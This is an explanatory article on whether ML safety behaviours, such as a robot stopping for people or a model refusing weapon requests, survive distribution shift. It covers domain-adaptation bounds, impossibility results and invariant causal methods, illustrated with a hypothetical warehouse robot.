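# When safety behaviours learned in familiar states hold up in unfamiliar ones

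## What it means for a safety behaviour to hold outside its training conditions

A machine-learning system learns its behaviour in a limited range of situations, from examples or by trial and error, and people then use it in others. Some of what it learns concerns safety, as when a warehouse robot learns to stop for people or a chat model learns to refuse requests for help with a weapon. Developers can test such a behaviour at length in the situations they trained on, but the system will later be used in situations that differ from these, sometimes slightly and sometimes in ways nobody anticipated. Any such difference is called distribution shift. Whether a safety behaviour "holds" under distribution shift depends on the kind of difference and on what counts as holding.

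### Policies, states and support

A state is the situation at one moment, such as where things are and how fast they move or, for a language model, the text so far. A policy is the rule a system uses to choose an action from what it observes. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) defines it as a function from states to probabilities over actions. In the usual notation, π(a | s) is the probability that policy π takes action a in state s. Real systems observe only part of the state. A robot's camera image does not show how slippery the floor is, so two different states can look identical to the robot.

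The safety behaviour is the part of the policy that avoids or limits harm by stopping, refusing, slowing down or asking. It is separate from skill at the task. Tsai, Lyu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* that a household robot should keep to its safety requirements in unfamiliar situations even when it cannot do what someone asked. For example, a robot that fails to make coffee but does not damage the kitchen has kept its safety behaviour.

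Training conditions are the range of situations in which the system learned its policy, together with how often each came up. Their support is, roughly, the set of situations that had a non-zero chance of occurring. Chen and Xia (2026) define support exactly in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*. A point belongs to the support if every open region around it has positive probability. The definition uses regions because, for a continuous quantity such as distance, any exact value has probability zero.

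For language models, the boundary between situations inside and outside the training conditions is hard to draw. Plaut, in *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, a research agenda from the University of California, Berkeley, notes that developers first train these models on an enormous amount of text, most of which they do not publish, and then on examples of the conduct they want. A situation that is new relative to the later training may be familiar from the earlier text. *Broadening the training set for alignment*, a post by a former researcher on neural-network models of the brain, objects that a simple division into "inside" and "outside" leaves out how far outside a case lies.

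### What "holds" can mean

In the most literal sense, a safety behaviour holds if the system takes the same action as it did in training. This is easy to check but often the wrong criterion. A robot that starts to brake two metres from a person may be safe on dry concrete, but on a slick floor the same action ends in a collision. Braking earlier would keep the robot safe, even though it is a different action from the one learned in training.

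Engineers more often set a limit on an average. *Probabilistically Safe Policy Transfer* (Held, McCarthy and colleagues, 2017) requires the expected damage under a policy to stay below a fixed threshold, and suggests that for a self-driving car this might mean fewer than 0.1 expected major accidents per 100 million miles. Wachi and colleagues describe a limit on expected total cost as one of the most popular formulations in safe reinforcement learning, the study of systems that learn by trial and reward under a safety constraint. A single run can still exceed such a limit, as *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states of its own constraint on expected cost.

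The average number of violations also doesn't determine how often a run contains any violation. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) show that limiting the average is not equivalent to limiting the probability of a collision during a run. Suppose one robot bumps into somebody once on each of ten working days out of a hundred, and another bumps into people ten times on a single day out of a hundred. Both average 0.1 bumps a day, but the chance of a day with any bump is 10% for the first and 1% for the second. A low average does keep this chance low, because the chance of at least one violation can never exceed the expected number of violations. But the reverse doesn't hold, because many violations can happen on the same day.

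The strictest reading is that the policy commits no violation in any safety-critical state. Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker (2026), in *SAFEADAPT*, define these as states where at least one available action could lead straight to an unsafe state. They count a policy as safe only if its top-ranked action is safe in every such state. The share of critical states in which a policy chooses safely can differ widely from the share of its runs that are free of violations. In Frozen Lake, a small grid that an agent must cross without falling into holes, they retrained a safe policy on a new layout of holes and then tested it on the old one. It still chose safely in 88% of the old layout's critical states, but only 10% of its runs there were free of violations. In another grid, where the agent must avoid poisoned apples, the retrained policy was safe in 93% of critical states and in 100% of runs,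 because its remaining errors were in states it did not visit.

This difference matters under distribution shift because an average depends on how often each state comes up, so it can worsen even when the policy has not changed. Anisimov and colleagues prove that, in their setting, a guarantee for every critical state holds however those frequencies change. Their proof requires a finite set of states, a complete list of the critical ones, and a correct label for each action. It does not cover a state missing from the list or an action whose consequences have changed.

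Someone also has to decide which states matter. *Look Before You Jump In* (2026), a benchmark of whether robot models decline household instructions that would cause harm, takes its hazards from a British housing standard and an international guide to child safety. It leaves out hazards its simulator cannot represent, including gas leaks, chemical burns and clothing that catches fire, so even a perfect score would not show that a model declines instructions that could cause them.

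### How conditions can change

Let x stand for what the system observes and y for the right response. *Shift Happens* (2021) defines dataset shift as any change in the joint distribution of x and y. That distribution is the product of P(x), how often each observation occurs, and P(y | x), which response is right given the observation, so a shift can come from a change in either factor.

In covariate shift only P(x) changes. *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), gives a physical example. IIHS drove three 2023 car models at 25 mph towards a dummy crossing the road in the dark or under added lighting. The dummy normally wears a black shirt and blue trousers. When researchers put reflective strips on its limbs, much like those on road workers' clothing, a Honda CR-V and a Mazda CX-5 did not slow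 at all under any lighting, while a Subaru Forester braked hard every time. A car should brake for a pedestrian in either outfit, so the case has the form of covariate shift, but IIHS does not know why the two systems failed. *AAA: Pedestrian Safety Systems for Vehicles Improving*, in the AASHTO Journal, reports that in later tests of four cars by the motoring organisation AAA, the effects of high-visibility clothing at night ranged from better avoidance to a complete loss of detection.

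For language models, the counterpart is a harmful request in unfamiliar wording. The model should still refuse when a user rephrases the request in a rare dialect or hides it inside a story. Plaut also counts deliberate attempts of this kind, known as jailbreaks, as distribution shift, although an adversary chooses the new inputs.

Mechanism shift, which much of the literature calls concept shift, is a change in P(y | x). *A Unifying Causal Framework for Analyzing Dataset Shift-stable Learning Algorithms* (2019) describes it causally, as a change in how a variable depends on its direct causes. For example, if a warehouse seals its floor with a coating that looks the same but halves the grip, a robot that sees the same person at the same distance must now brake sooner. Similarly, if a regulator warns against taking two common drugs together after a language model has finished training, a reassuring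 answer to the same user question becomes dangerous. *Shift Happens* calls such changes hard to adapt to in general, because the relation between x and y has changed in an unknown way.

A different difficulty arises when a safety behaviour is needed in states outside the support. Held and colleagues describe the common practice of training a robot in an isolated area where it cannot break anything important. Such an area would probably contain no people, so every state with a person in it lies outside the support, and a stopping behaviour is meant for those states. A language model that has only answered questions is in a similar position when a developer gives it a tool that deletes files, although its original training text may well have described such tools.

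Chen and Xia prove that the training distribution does not determine P(y | x) outside its support. Two rules can agree on every state that training could produce, disagree on everything else, and fit the training data equally well. The training data therefore can't show whether the mechanism has changed outside the support. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) illustrates covariate shift with a classifier that learns cats and dogs from photographs and is then given cartoons. People know enough about cats to see that the labels carry over to cartoons, but no set of photographs could establish this. The standard correction for covariate shift, which *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) traces to Shimodaira (2000), weights each training example by q(x)/p(x), its frequency in use divided by its frequency in training. This correction fails for a related reason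 where p(x) is zero, because there is no example to weight.

Real changes mix these kinds, and the remedies differ. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, took a model that predicted employment with 70% accuracy in West Virginia, where it learned, and 61% in Maryland. Their method builds a shared population, weighted towards people common in both states, and splits the rise in error into three terms:

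- the extra error from moving from the West Virginia population to the shared one, with West Virginia's relation between demographics and employment held fixed;
- the extra error from switching to Maryland's relation, with the shared population held fixed;
- the extra error from moving from the shared population to Maryland's, which includes people rare or absent in the training data.

If most of the new cases are harder but still familiar, reweighting the old data may be enough. If the relation between features and labels has changed, developers may need new labels or new features, and if the new cases involve unfamiliar people, they need data about those people.

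### A warehouse robot and two rules for stopping

A hypothetical robot that must stop for people might learn to recognise them by body shape (rule S) or by high-visibility vests (rule V). It makes an error if it drives on when a person is in the way or stops when no one is, though only the first error can injure someone. At sites A and B, most workers wear vests. At site C, which is new, visitors wear none and spare vests hang on racks.

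| Rule | Error at site A | Error at site B | Average over A and B | Error at site C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S (body shape) | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| V (vests) | 3% | 10% | 6.5% | 90% |

The average assumes equal amounts of data from A and B, but V has the lowest average error for any mixture that includes some data from site A. A developer who trains to minimise that error therefore gets V, and at site C the robot drives at visitors and stops for coat racks. Vests are used differently in real warehouses. Amazon describes a vest that transmits a signal so that robots slow down or reroute around its wearer, which means the robots do not depend on the vest's appearance.

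The kind of shift at site C depends on which features are used to describe it. Described by vests alone, it is a mechanism shift, because a vest used to indicate a person and now usually indicates a rack. Described by the whole camera image, it is a covariate shift, because a person without a vest is still a person, and such people have only become common. If nobody without a vest ever crossed the floor at A or B, those images also lie outside the support of the data from those sites. Cai and colleagues' method allows for this dependence, since it accepts any chosen set of features and can find the relation stable for one set and unstable for another.

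### When the training data do not settle the right action

In the warehouse, somebody who looked at the images could say which rule was right. Plaut argues that in other cases nothing in the training data shows which rule is right. Suppose a robot learned to make coffee on a counter that held only mugs and ingredients, and in use it encounters a vase. Breaking the vase could be good, bad or neutral, and the robot's training data are consistent with all three. Adding vases to the training data would settle this case, but a general-purpose system will encounter other new objects, as well as situations that did not exist when training ended. Plaut therefore concludes that no policy learned from the training data alone can be right everywhere. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), on Google's robot models, makes a similar point about the scale of the problem, calling the common-sense constraints of human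 surroundings innumerable.

*Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (2019) in effect offers a reply. Suppose the robot arrives in a room where people have been living and the vase is still whole. Most careless ways of moving about the room would have broken it, so the occupants probably took care, and probably want it whole. The paper turns this reasoning into an algorithm that infers preferences from the state in which the robot starts. The algorithm would help less with a vase delivered a minute ago, because the occupants would have had little time to break it. This is a good answer to the vase problem, but it does not refute Plaut, whose claim concerns what the training data alone can settle. The algorithm also relies on a new observation and an assumption about how people behave.

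The example is also weaker for robots built on models trained on a lot of text about vases. Only narrower questions remain open for them, such as whether this owner wants this vase thrown out. Systems also do not resolve ambiguities at random. *Understanding and Controlling LLM Generalization* is another research agenda, about which of several policies that fit training about equally well a language model tends to learn by default. A helpful default would make many ambiguities harmless, but the ambiguous data cannot show that the default is helpful.

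Plaut argues that shift matters because developers would presumably not release a system that misbehaved in training, so misbehaviour in use probably comes from some difference between training and use. Plaut also lists exceptions. Developers may have missed a fault in training because it was rare, or seen it and accepted it. V's 3% error at site A is such a fault, and an injury there would involve no shift. Systems that each behave safely alone may cause harm together, and Plaut regards the technical problems behind privacy as largely unrelated to shift. *Learning Theory*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), likewise lists a shift in inputs as one cause of unsafe behaviour, alongside mistaken reward signals and failures of human oversight. It lists adversarial prompts separately, whereas Plaut counts them as shift.

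Where the risk of failure does come from shift, a safety behaviour might still protect people in three cases. The new states may be close enough to the old ones that a policy that was right in the old states is nearly right in the new ones. A formal bound can make this claim precise once somebody has chosen a measure of distance. Or the relation the policy relies on may not have changed. At site C, for example, the link between body shape and people is the same even though the building looks different. If neither is true, the system has to notice this in time and have a safe alternative, such as stopping or asking for help.

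## What the distance between training and new conditions can guarantee

When a company moves a robot from one warehouse to another, it usually has labelled data from the old site, meaning observations paired with the right response, but at best unlabelled camera images from the new one. A domain adaptation bound is an upper limit on the error in the new conditions that combines the error in training with a measure of how much the two sets of conditions differ. Most later work builds on the version that Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010) proved in *A theory of learning from different domains*. Their version covers decisions with two possible answers, such as stopping or driving on.

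### The bound and its three terms

Let H be the set of rules the developer is choosing among, and let h be any one of them. Write e(h) for the share of cases that h gets wrong in training conditions and e′(h) for the share it gets wrong in the new conditions. Then

e′(h) ≤ e(h) + ½d + λ.

Here d is the HΔH-divergence (read "H delta H"). Any two rules in H disagree with each other with some frequency in training conditions and some frequency in the new ones. The divergence is twice the largest gap between those two frequencies over all pairs of rules in H, so half of it lies between 0 and 1. The last term, λ, is the smallest sum of training error and error in the new conditions that any single rule in H achieves, and h* is the rule that achieves it.

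The proof has three steps:

1. If h is wrong about a case, then either h* is also wrong about it or the two rules disagree. So e′(h) is at most e′(h*) plus the frequency with which h and h* disagree in the new conditions.
2. By the definition of d, that frequency exceeds their disagreement in training by at most ½d.
3. In training, the two rules can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so they disagree in at most e(h) + e(h*) of cases.

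Adding these up gives the bound, because the two errors of h* make up λ.

A developer can measure the first term from labelled training data. The second needs only unlabelled observations from the training and new conditions, since counting how often two rules disagree doesn't require knowing which is right. But λ includes an error rate in the new conditions, which nobody can estimate without labels from those conditions. Ben-David and colleagues point out that a developer with enough of those labels would not need to adapt an old rule. In their test on classifying product reviews as positive or negative, they assume that λ is negligible because words of praise mean much the same for books as for kitchen goods.

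### The two stopping rules again

Suppose H contains only the warehouse robot's two rules, S (body shape) and V (vests), and that their errors are independent at each site. The rules disagree when exactly one is wrong, which happens in 0.10 × 0.97 + 0.90 × 0.03 = 12.4% of cases at site A, 18% at site B and 82% at site C. For a move from A to C, the second term is 0.82 − 0.124 = 0.696. The best joint rule for that move is S, with an error of 0.10 at each site, so λ is 0.20. For a move from A to B, the best joint rule is V, and λ is 0.13.

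| Move | Rule | Error at A | ½d | λ | Bound | True error at new site |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | V | 0.03 | 0.056 | 0.13 | 0.216 | 0.10 |
| A to B | S | 0.10 | 0.056 | 0.13 | 0.286 | 0.10 |
| A to C | V | 0.03 | 0.696 | 0.20 | 0.926 | 0.90 |
| A to C | S | 0.10 | 0.696 | 0.20 | 0.996 | 0.10 |

The bound is loose but informative for the small move to B. For the move to C, it is nearly exact for the bad rule, V, but almost uninformative for the good one, S. The second term depends on the largest gap for any pair of rules, so V's collapse at C raises the bound for S too, although S performs exactly as it did before.

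The table also uses a value of λ that a real developer would not have. Without labels from site C, the developer would know only that the rules disagree in 82% of cases there. At least one rule is wrong in each of those cases, so one of them must err in at least 41% of all cases at the site. That is a good reason to stop and investigate, but the developer couldn't tell from it which rule failed, because the disagreement rate would be the same if S had failed and V had kept working.

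### What the bound gives on real data

An estimate of d from a finite sample needs a margin for chance, which Ben-David and colleagues put at 4√((2v log(2m) + log(2/δ))/m). Here m is the number of unlabelled observations from each place, 1 − δ is the confidence level, and v is the VC dimension of H, the largest number of points that rules in H can label in every possible combination. In the review test, v was 1,601 and there were between 5,000 and 6,000 unlabelled reviews of each product type. With 6,000 reviews and 95% confidence, the margin alone is about 9, on a scale where 1 means a rule is always wrong. A margin of 0.1 would take roughly 100 million reviews of each type.

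The researchers knew they had far too little data for the bound to give meaningful numbers, so they used it to compare cases. They trained a classifier to tell reviews of one product type from reviews of another and used its success as a measure of distance. Models trained on product types further from clothing made more errors on clothing reviews. For books and DVDs, the distance alone was well above 0.5, the error rate of random guessing. The theory therefore ranked the sources of data usefully but guaranteed nothing about any of them. A classifier that misses some differences also underestimates the distance, so a bound based on that estimate may be too low to serve as a guarantee. Computing the distance exactly is intractable even for simple linear rules.

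Later bounds have much the same problem. Breitholtz and Johansson (2023), in *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks*, listed 25 published bounds. Twenty-two contain a term that cannot be calculated from the available data, and none of the original papers computed its bound in full. Breitholtz and Johansson then computed four bounds on two image tasks, handwritten digits and X-rays. The conditions were favourable, because the correct label for each image stayed the same and every new image could also have occurred in training. All four bounds still came out above 1. Some became tight once the researchers used part of the training data to choose a starting point for the analysis. The tightest bound that they could estimate reweights the training examples, as the standard correction for covariate shift does.

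### When matching the inputs makes things worse

Since the second term can be estimated from unlabelled data, many methods try to shrink it. *Domain Adversarial Neural Networks for Domain Generalization* (Sicilia, Zhao and Hwang, 2021) describes the best-known design. One network turns each input into a set of features, and a second predicts from those features which place the input came from. The first network is trained to do its task while making the second fail. If this works, the features from the two places look alike and the second term is close to zero.

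Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, show with a small example how this can fail. Training inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0, and new inputs evenly between 1 and 2. The right answer is 1 for anything between −½ and 1½, and 0 otherwise, so one simple rule is perfect on both sets and λ is 0. Suppose we add 1 to every training input and subtract 1 from every new one. Both sets are now spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the distance between them is zero by any measure. But the training input −0.25, whose right answer is 1, and the new input 1.75, whose right answer is 0, have both become 0.75. The right answers differ in the same way for every other matched pair, so any rule is wrong about each point in exactly one of the two sets. Its two error rates therefore add up to 1, and a rule with no training error is wrong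 about every new case. The second term is zero, but λ has risen from 0 to 1, and a developer without labels from the new conditions would not see it rise. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) reports another small example in which the matching is perfect and the error on new inputs is arbitrarily bad.

The same thing can happen in the warehouse. If vests appear equally often at A and C, and a robot describes each image only by whether it contains a vest, its descriptions will match perfectly across the two sites but leave out the body shapes that rule S depends on.

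Zhao and colleagues also prove a lower bound for any method that matches features:

e(h) + e′(h) ≥ ½(D_answers − D_features)².

D_answers measures how much the frequencies of the right answers differ between the two places, and D_features does the same for the features. Both are Jensen-Shannon distances, which run from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. The result applies when D_answers is at least as large as D_features. Suppose someone is in the robot's way in 10% of cases at one site and 50% at another, and the features match perfectly. The result then guarantees that the two error rates add up to at least 7%. A direct count gives at least 40%, because with matched features the robot stops equally often at both sites, while the rates at which it should stop differ by 40 percentage points. The lower bound also accounts only for failures caused by differences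 in how often each answer is right. In the example with shifted intervals, half of the right answers are 1 in both places, so the bound is 0 although the errors add up to 1, as the paper acknowledges.

It is less clear how often this happens in practice. In four transfers between collections of digit images, Zhao and colleagues found that accuracy on the new collection rose within the first ten rounds of training and then slowly fell, while accuracy on the training collection kept rising. Yet matching often helps a lot. Wang and Mao (2024), in *On f-Divergence Principled Domain Adaptation*, tested it on Office-Home, a benchmark with four styles of image, including clip art and real-world images. Average accuracy in the new style rose from 46.1% without adaptation to 70.2% with their best method. Matching features is therefore a reasonable way to improve a system, but a small distance after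 matching is not evidence that the system is safe.

### What no method can do without new labels

*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) proves that a better algorithm alone would not prevent these failures. The paper considers three assumptions: that the divergence is small, that λ is small, and that the right answer to each input has not changed (covariate shift). The first two together allow successful learning. If either is missing, the third cannot replace it, whatever the algorithm and however much unlabelled data it has.

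One example can be pictured as the millimetre marks on a ruler. In training, the system sees only odd marks, and the right answer is always 0. In use, it sees only even marks, and the right answer is always 1. The rules in H are cut-offs, which give one answer below some point and the other above it. Two cut-offs disagree on a stretch of the ruler, and any stretch contains almost the same share of the odd marks as of the even ones, so the divergence is tiny. No mark appears in both training and use, so no mark's right answer has changed. A system that learned to always answer 0 is still wrong every time in use. Each new mark is a millimetre from a familiar one, but that helps only if the right answer changes slowly from one situation to the next.

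The general proof uses two worlds that produce the same training data and the same unlabelled data but have opposite right answers in the new conditions. An algorithm cannot distinguish the two worlds from this data. The error rates of any rule it produces add up to 1 across the two worlds, so the rule is wrong at least half the time in one of them. Chen and Xia's result about inputs outside the support has a similar basis, but a shared support would not remove the problem here, because the example still works if every new mark has some very small chance of appearing in training.

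The same paper also tests reweighting as a remedy. Suppose inputs run from 0 to 1, and the right answer in training is 1 up to 0.85, 0 from there to 0.95, and 1 above that. All new inputs lie above 0.95. The best single cut-off in training answers 0 above 0.85. Reweighting puts the weight on the training inputs above 0.95, which changes the answer there to 1. If the right answer for the new inputs is still 1, reweighting turns a rule that is always wrong on them into one that is always right. If the right answer has changed to 0, reweighting does the reverse, and the developer would have the same data in both cases.

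Ben-David and Urner show in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* that the number of examples needed can grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows, even under the stronger assumption that some simple rule gets every new case right. They also find settings where most of those examples can be unlabelled, which makes them much easier to collect.

### Tighter measures and what they assume

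Newer bounds are tighter because they assume more or compare fewer rules. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, remove λ. They start from the identity that the error in the new conditions equals the training error plus the increase in how often the rule disagrees with the truth. Since the truth is unknown in the new conditions, they search for a "critic", another rule that agrees with the first as much as possible in training and disagrees with it as much as possible in the new conditions. They then assume that disagreement with the truth has increased by no more than disagreement with the critic. Their reason is that they chose the critic to make this increase as large as possible, and the truth was not chosen that way.

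On a wide range of image benchmarks, the resulting bound held effectively every time, and it stayed informative even when accuracy fell by as much as 70%. Methods that only estimate the new accuracy tended to be too optimistic, especially where the true accuracy was lowest. Of these bounds, this one has the best practical result, but it depends on future shifts being similar enough to the tested ones for its assumption to hold.

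The warehouse shows how the assumption could fail. If S and V are the only available critics, the bound on V's error at site C is 0.03 + 0.696 = 0.726, but the true error is 0.90. S is wrong in some cases, so V's disagreement with S increases by less than V's disagreement with the truth. A richer set of critics that included the truth would fix this, and the method does use a richer set, made of linear functions of a network's features. The search can also miss the worst critic, and *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) warns that the bound then looks tighter but may be false.

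Wang and Mao keep λ but narrow the comparison. One version of their measure considers only rules whose training error is below a chosen cut-off, since a rule that failed in training is not a serious candidate. They note that too strict a cut-off can raise λ by excluding the best joint rule. At the warehouse, a cut-off of 5% leaves only V, and λ rises from 0.20 to 0.93. A cut-off of 10% includes S again, but the divergence is then as large as before. No cut-off keeps S and removes V, because V had the lower error at site A. To prefer S, the developer needs another kind of evidence, such as a relation that has stayed the same across several sites.

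### From average error to rare accidents

All of these bounds limit average error, but a safety behaviour may matter in only a tiny share of cases. Suppose a developer has a bound of 1% for a new warehouse, far better than any in the table above. The robot makes 50,000 decisions a day, and in one of every 10,000 a person steps out from behind a rack. If the robot drives at the person every time but gets every other decision right, it drives at five people a day with an error of only 0.01%, a hundredth of what the bound allows.

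More generally, if critical cases make up a share p of all cases, an overall error bound of b ensures only that the failure rate among critical cases is at most b/p. This limit is informative only when b is smaller than p. To guarantee at most 1% failures when someone steps out, the developer would need an overall bound of one in a million.

The divergence can also stay small when the danger grows. Suppose people start stepping out ten times as often, in one case in every 1,000, up from one in 10,000, and nothing else changes. The rate at which any two rules disagree can then change by at most 0.0009, so the two sets of conditions are almost identical by this measure, even though the faulty robot now drives at 50 people a day.

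Giving rare accidents more weight in the average also loosens the bound. The developer could treat a missed person as 10,000 times as bad as a needless stop, so that rare accidents dominate. But these theorems usually assume losses between 0 and 1, so the developer has to divide every loss by 10,000 to apply one, then multiply the result by 10,000. A slack of 0.01 in the bound then becomes equivalent to 100 needless stops per decision, or one missed person in every hundred decisions. Wang and Mao also require a symmetric loss, one that stays the same if the right and wrong answers swap places, and this one does not.

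It works better to apply the whole argument to the critical cases alone. Testing then takes much less work. If a robot passes 300 staged trials without a failure, the developer can be about 95% confident that it fails in fewer than 1% of such trials. Meeting 300 of these cases in ordinary work would take about three million decisions. However, to measure the divergence within critical cases, the developer must pick them out from the new site's unlabelled images, which means recognising whether a person is in the way, the same task the robot has to perform. A separate sensor might do this, or people could label enough images, but then the method no longer works from unlabelled images alone.

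The other reply is to bound the worst case. Anisimov and colleagues do this for a finite list of critical states, with a guarantee that holds for every state on the list however often it occurs. A less demanding approach assumes that no situation becomes more than k times as common. If the expected harm in each situation also stays the same, total expected harm rises to at most k times its training level. In the example, k is 10, so the bound correctly allows for ten times as many accidents. To stay within Held and colleagues' suggested accident limit after such a shift, a car would need an accident rate in training below a tenth of that limit.

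Bounds that multiply the training error in this way are less common than bounds that add a distance to it, as the tables in *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory* by Redko, Morvant and colleagues (2020) show. Multiplicative bounds suit rare accidents better, because they limit the relative increase in an accident's frequency, however rare it was in training. However, Breitholtz and Johansson found that multiplying can magnify the uncertainty from a limited sample. It also gives no limit for a situation outside the training support, because k is then infinite.

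## Relying on causal relations that do not change

Comparing sites A and B gives the warehouse developer a reason to prefer body shape (rule S) to vests (rule V). V's error rises from 3% at A to 10% at B, while S's stays at 10%, so something about vests differs between the two sites and could differ more at the next site.

Several methods build on this comparison. They take data from several environments, such as different warehouses, hospitals or cities, and rely only on cues whose relation to the right response is the same in all of them. Direct causes should provide such cues. For example, a disease's direct causes should produce it in much the same way at two hospitals, even if one has older patients. The link between the disease and a particular blood test is less reliable because it also depends on when each hospital's doctors order the test.

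### Searching for cues with a stable relation

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, assume that some set of cues K satisfies

Y = g(X_K, ε)

in every environment. Here Y is the outcome, X_K stands for the cues in the set, g is a fixed function, and ε is random noise that is independent of those cues and has the same distribution everywhere. The cues themselves can become more or less common in any way. For linear models, the paper proves that the direct causes of Y form such a set, as long as the environments differ only through changes to other variables. This can fail if a cause is missing from the set, if a hidden variable influences both Y and the cues, or if the process that produces Y has itself changed.

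Their method, invariant causal prediction, has three steps:

1. For every possible set of cues, including the empty set, test whether its relation to the outcome is the same in all environments.
2. Discard the sets that fail.
3. Return only the cues that belong to every set that passes.

To apply this to the warehouse, suppose that a body shape appears in 30% of scenes at A and 50% at B. At both sites, somebody is in the way in 90% of scenes with a body shape and 10% of scenes without one, which gives S its constant error rate of 10%. Suppose also that V errs equally often whether or not somebody is in the way, and independently of S.

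| Cues in the set | Scenes compared | Person in the way at A | Person in the way at B | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | All scenes | 34% | 50% | No |
| Body shape | Body shape visible | 90% | 90% | Yes |
| Vest | No vest visible | 1.6% | 10% | No |
| Both | Body shape but no vest | 22% | 50% | No |

Only body shape passes, so the method returns it. The method compares these frequencies rather than error rates because a rule's error rate can also change when people become more common. But if somebody were in the way equally often at A and B, the empty set would pass too, so no cue would belong to every passing set and the method would return nothing.

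If the assumption is true and each test wrongly rejects a stable set with probability at most α, then with probability at least 1 − α every returned cue belongs to K. This is because K passes unless its test wrongly rejects it, and when K passes, any cue common to all passing sets must be in K. So the method rarely returns a false cause, but it may miss true ones. It also does not guarantee a low error rate, since a rule that is wrong 10% of the time at every site is stable but may still be too dangerous to use.

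With data from site A alone, the method has nothing to compare, so every set passes and it returns nothing. Splitting A's data at random would not help, because both halves would have the same distribution. Peters and colleagues show that the developer may split the data by something the outcome does not affect, such as the hour of the day. This split would expose V if the night shift wore vests less often.

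Using only stable cues works less well at sites like A, where V works better, but the argument for doing so concerns the worst case. In *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning*, Rojas-Carulla (2015) proves that prediction from the invariant cues is optimal in an adversarial setting, where the new environment may be as unfavourable as possible so long as it keeps the invariant relation. Worst-case performance matters more for a safety behaviour than for a film recommender.

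### Learning invariant features from images

The number of sets to test doubles with each extra cue, so 20 cues already give more than a million. Images pose a further problem, because a single pixel has no stable relation to anything. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, therefore let the system learn its own features. Their method, IRM, has two parts: a function Φ that turns an observation into features, and a final step w that turns features into a prediction. Write R^e(w∘Φ) for the error of the combination in environment e. The objective is

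minimise Σ_e R^e(w∘Φ) over Φ and w, subject to: for every e, w minimises R^e(w̄∘Φ) over all w̄.

The constraint requires features for which the same final step is best in every training environment. If the features include vests, no single final step is best at both A and B, because the best weight to give a vest differs between them.

In a small example from the paper, X₁ causes the outcome Y, and Y causes X₂. The variance of X₁, and of the noise in Y, is 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. If a system uses both features, the best weights for X₁ and X₂ are 1/11 and 10/11 in the first environment, but 1/21 and 20/21 in the second. If it uses X₁ alone, the best weight is 1 in both. X₂ is the more useful feature in training, but if something fixes it at an extreme value, such as a million, any rule that gives it weight can make errors that grow without limit as that value grows. Invariant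 causal prediction also struggles here because it requires the noise in Y to stay the same across environments. IRM requires only that the average outcome, given the features, stay the same.

Solving this problem exactly is hard, since checking the constraint means solving another minimisation for each environment. The practical version, IRMv1, replaces the constraint with a penalty:

minimise Σ_e [ R^e(Φ) + λ · ‖∇_w R^e(w·Φ) at w = 1‖² ] over Φ.

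Φ now produces the prediction, and w is a number that multiplies it. The gradient ∇_w measures how fast the error in an environment would change if all predictions were scaled slightly up or down. If the gradient is zero in every environment, none would benefit from a different scale. λ sets how much weight the gradient term has relative to ordinary error, and with λ = 0 the method reduces to ordinary training on the pooled data.

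Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRMv1 on Coloured MNIST, a modified collection of handwritten digits. They labelled digits 0 to 4 as 0 and digits 5 to 9 as 1, then flipped the label at random in 25% of cases, so a model that recognised every digit would predict the label correctly 75% of the time. They then coloured each image red or green. Colour agreed with the label in 80% of images in one training environment and 90% in the other, but in only 10% of test images.

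| Method | Accuracy in training environments | Accuracy in test environment |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRMv1 | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary training on grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible use of digit shape alone | 75% | 75% |

Ordinary training learned to rely on the colour, much as the warehouse robot learned to rely on the vest. IRMv1 was about 17 points less accurate than ordinary training on the training data, but about 50 points more accurate in the test. However, Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) point out in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* that the comparison favoured IRMv1, because the original experiment chose its settings partly by accuracy on the test environment. A developer facing an unknown site couldn't do this. When Kamath and colleagues reran the task with a squared loss, IRMv1 generally did much better than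 ordinary training, but when they chose the settings from training data alone, the resulting model had a higher test loss than always predicting zero.

### How many environments the method needs

Two environments were enough for Coloured MNIST because it has one misleading cue. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) studies data with many misleading cues. In its model, some features have a fixed relation to the label, and d others have one that varies by environment. If observations are a linear mixture of these features, IRM's best solution is the ideal invariant rule only when there are more than d training environments. With d or fewer, its best solution uses the unstable features and scores better in training than the ideal rule.

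A combination of unstable cues can look stable. Suppose vests indicate a person with strength 3 at site A and 1 at site B, while floor markings do so with strength 1 at A and 3 at B. Their sum has strength 4 at both sites, so a method that checks only A and B would treat the combination as stable. At a third site where each cue has strength 1, the sum would fall to 2, showing that the combination is unstable. A camera image may contain hundreds of such cues, and few companies have labelled data from hundreds of warehouses.

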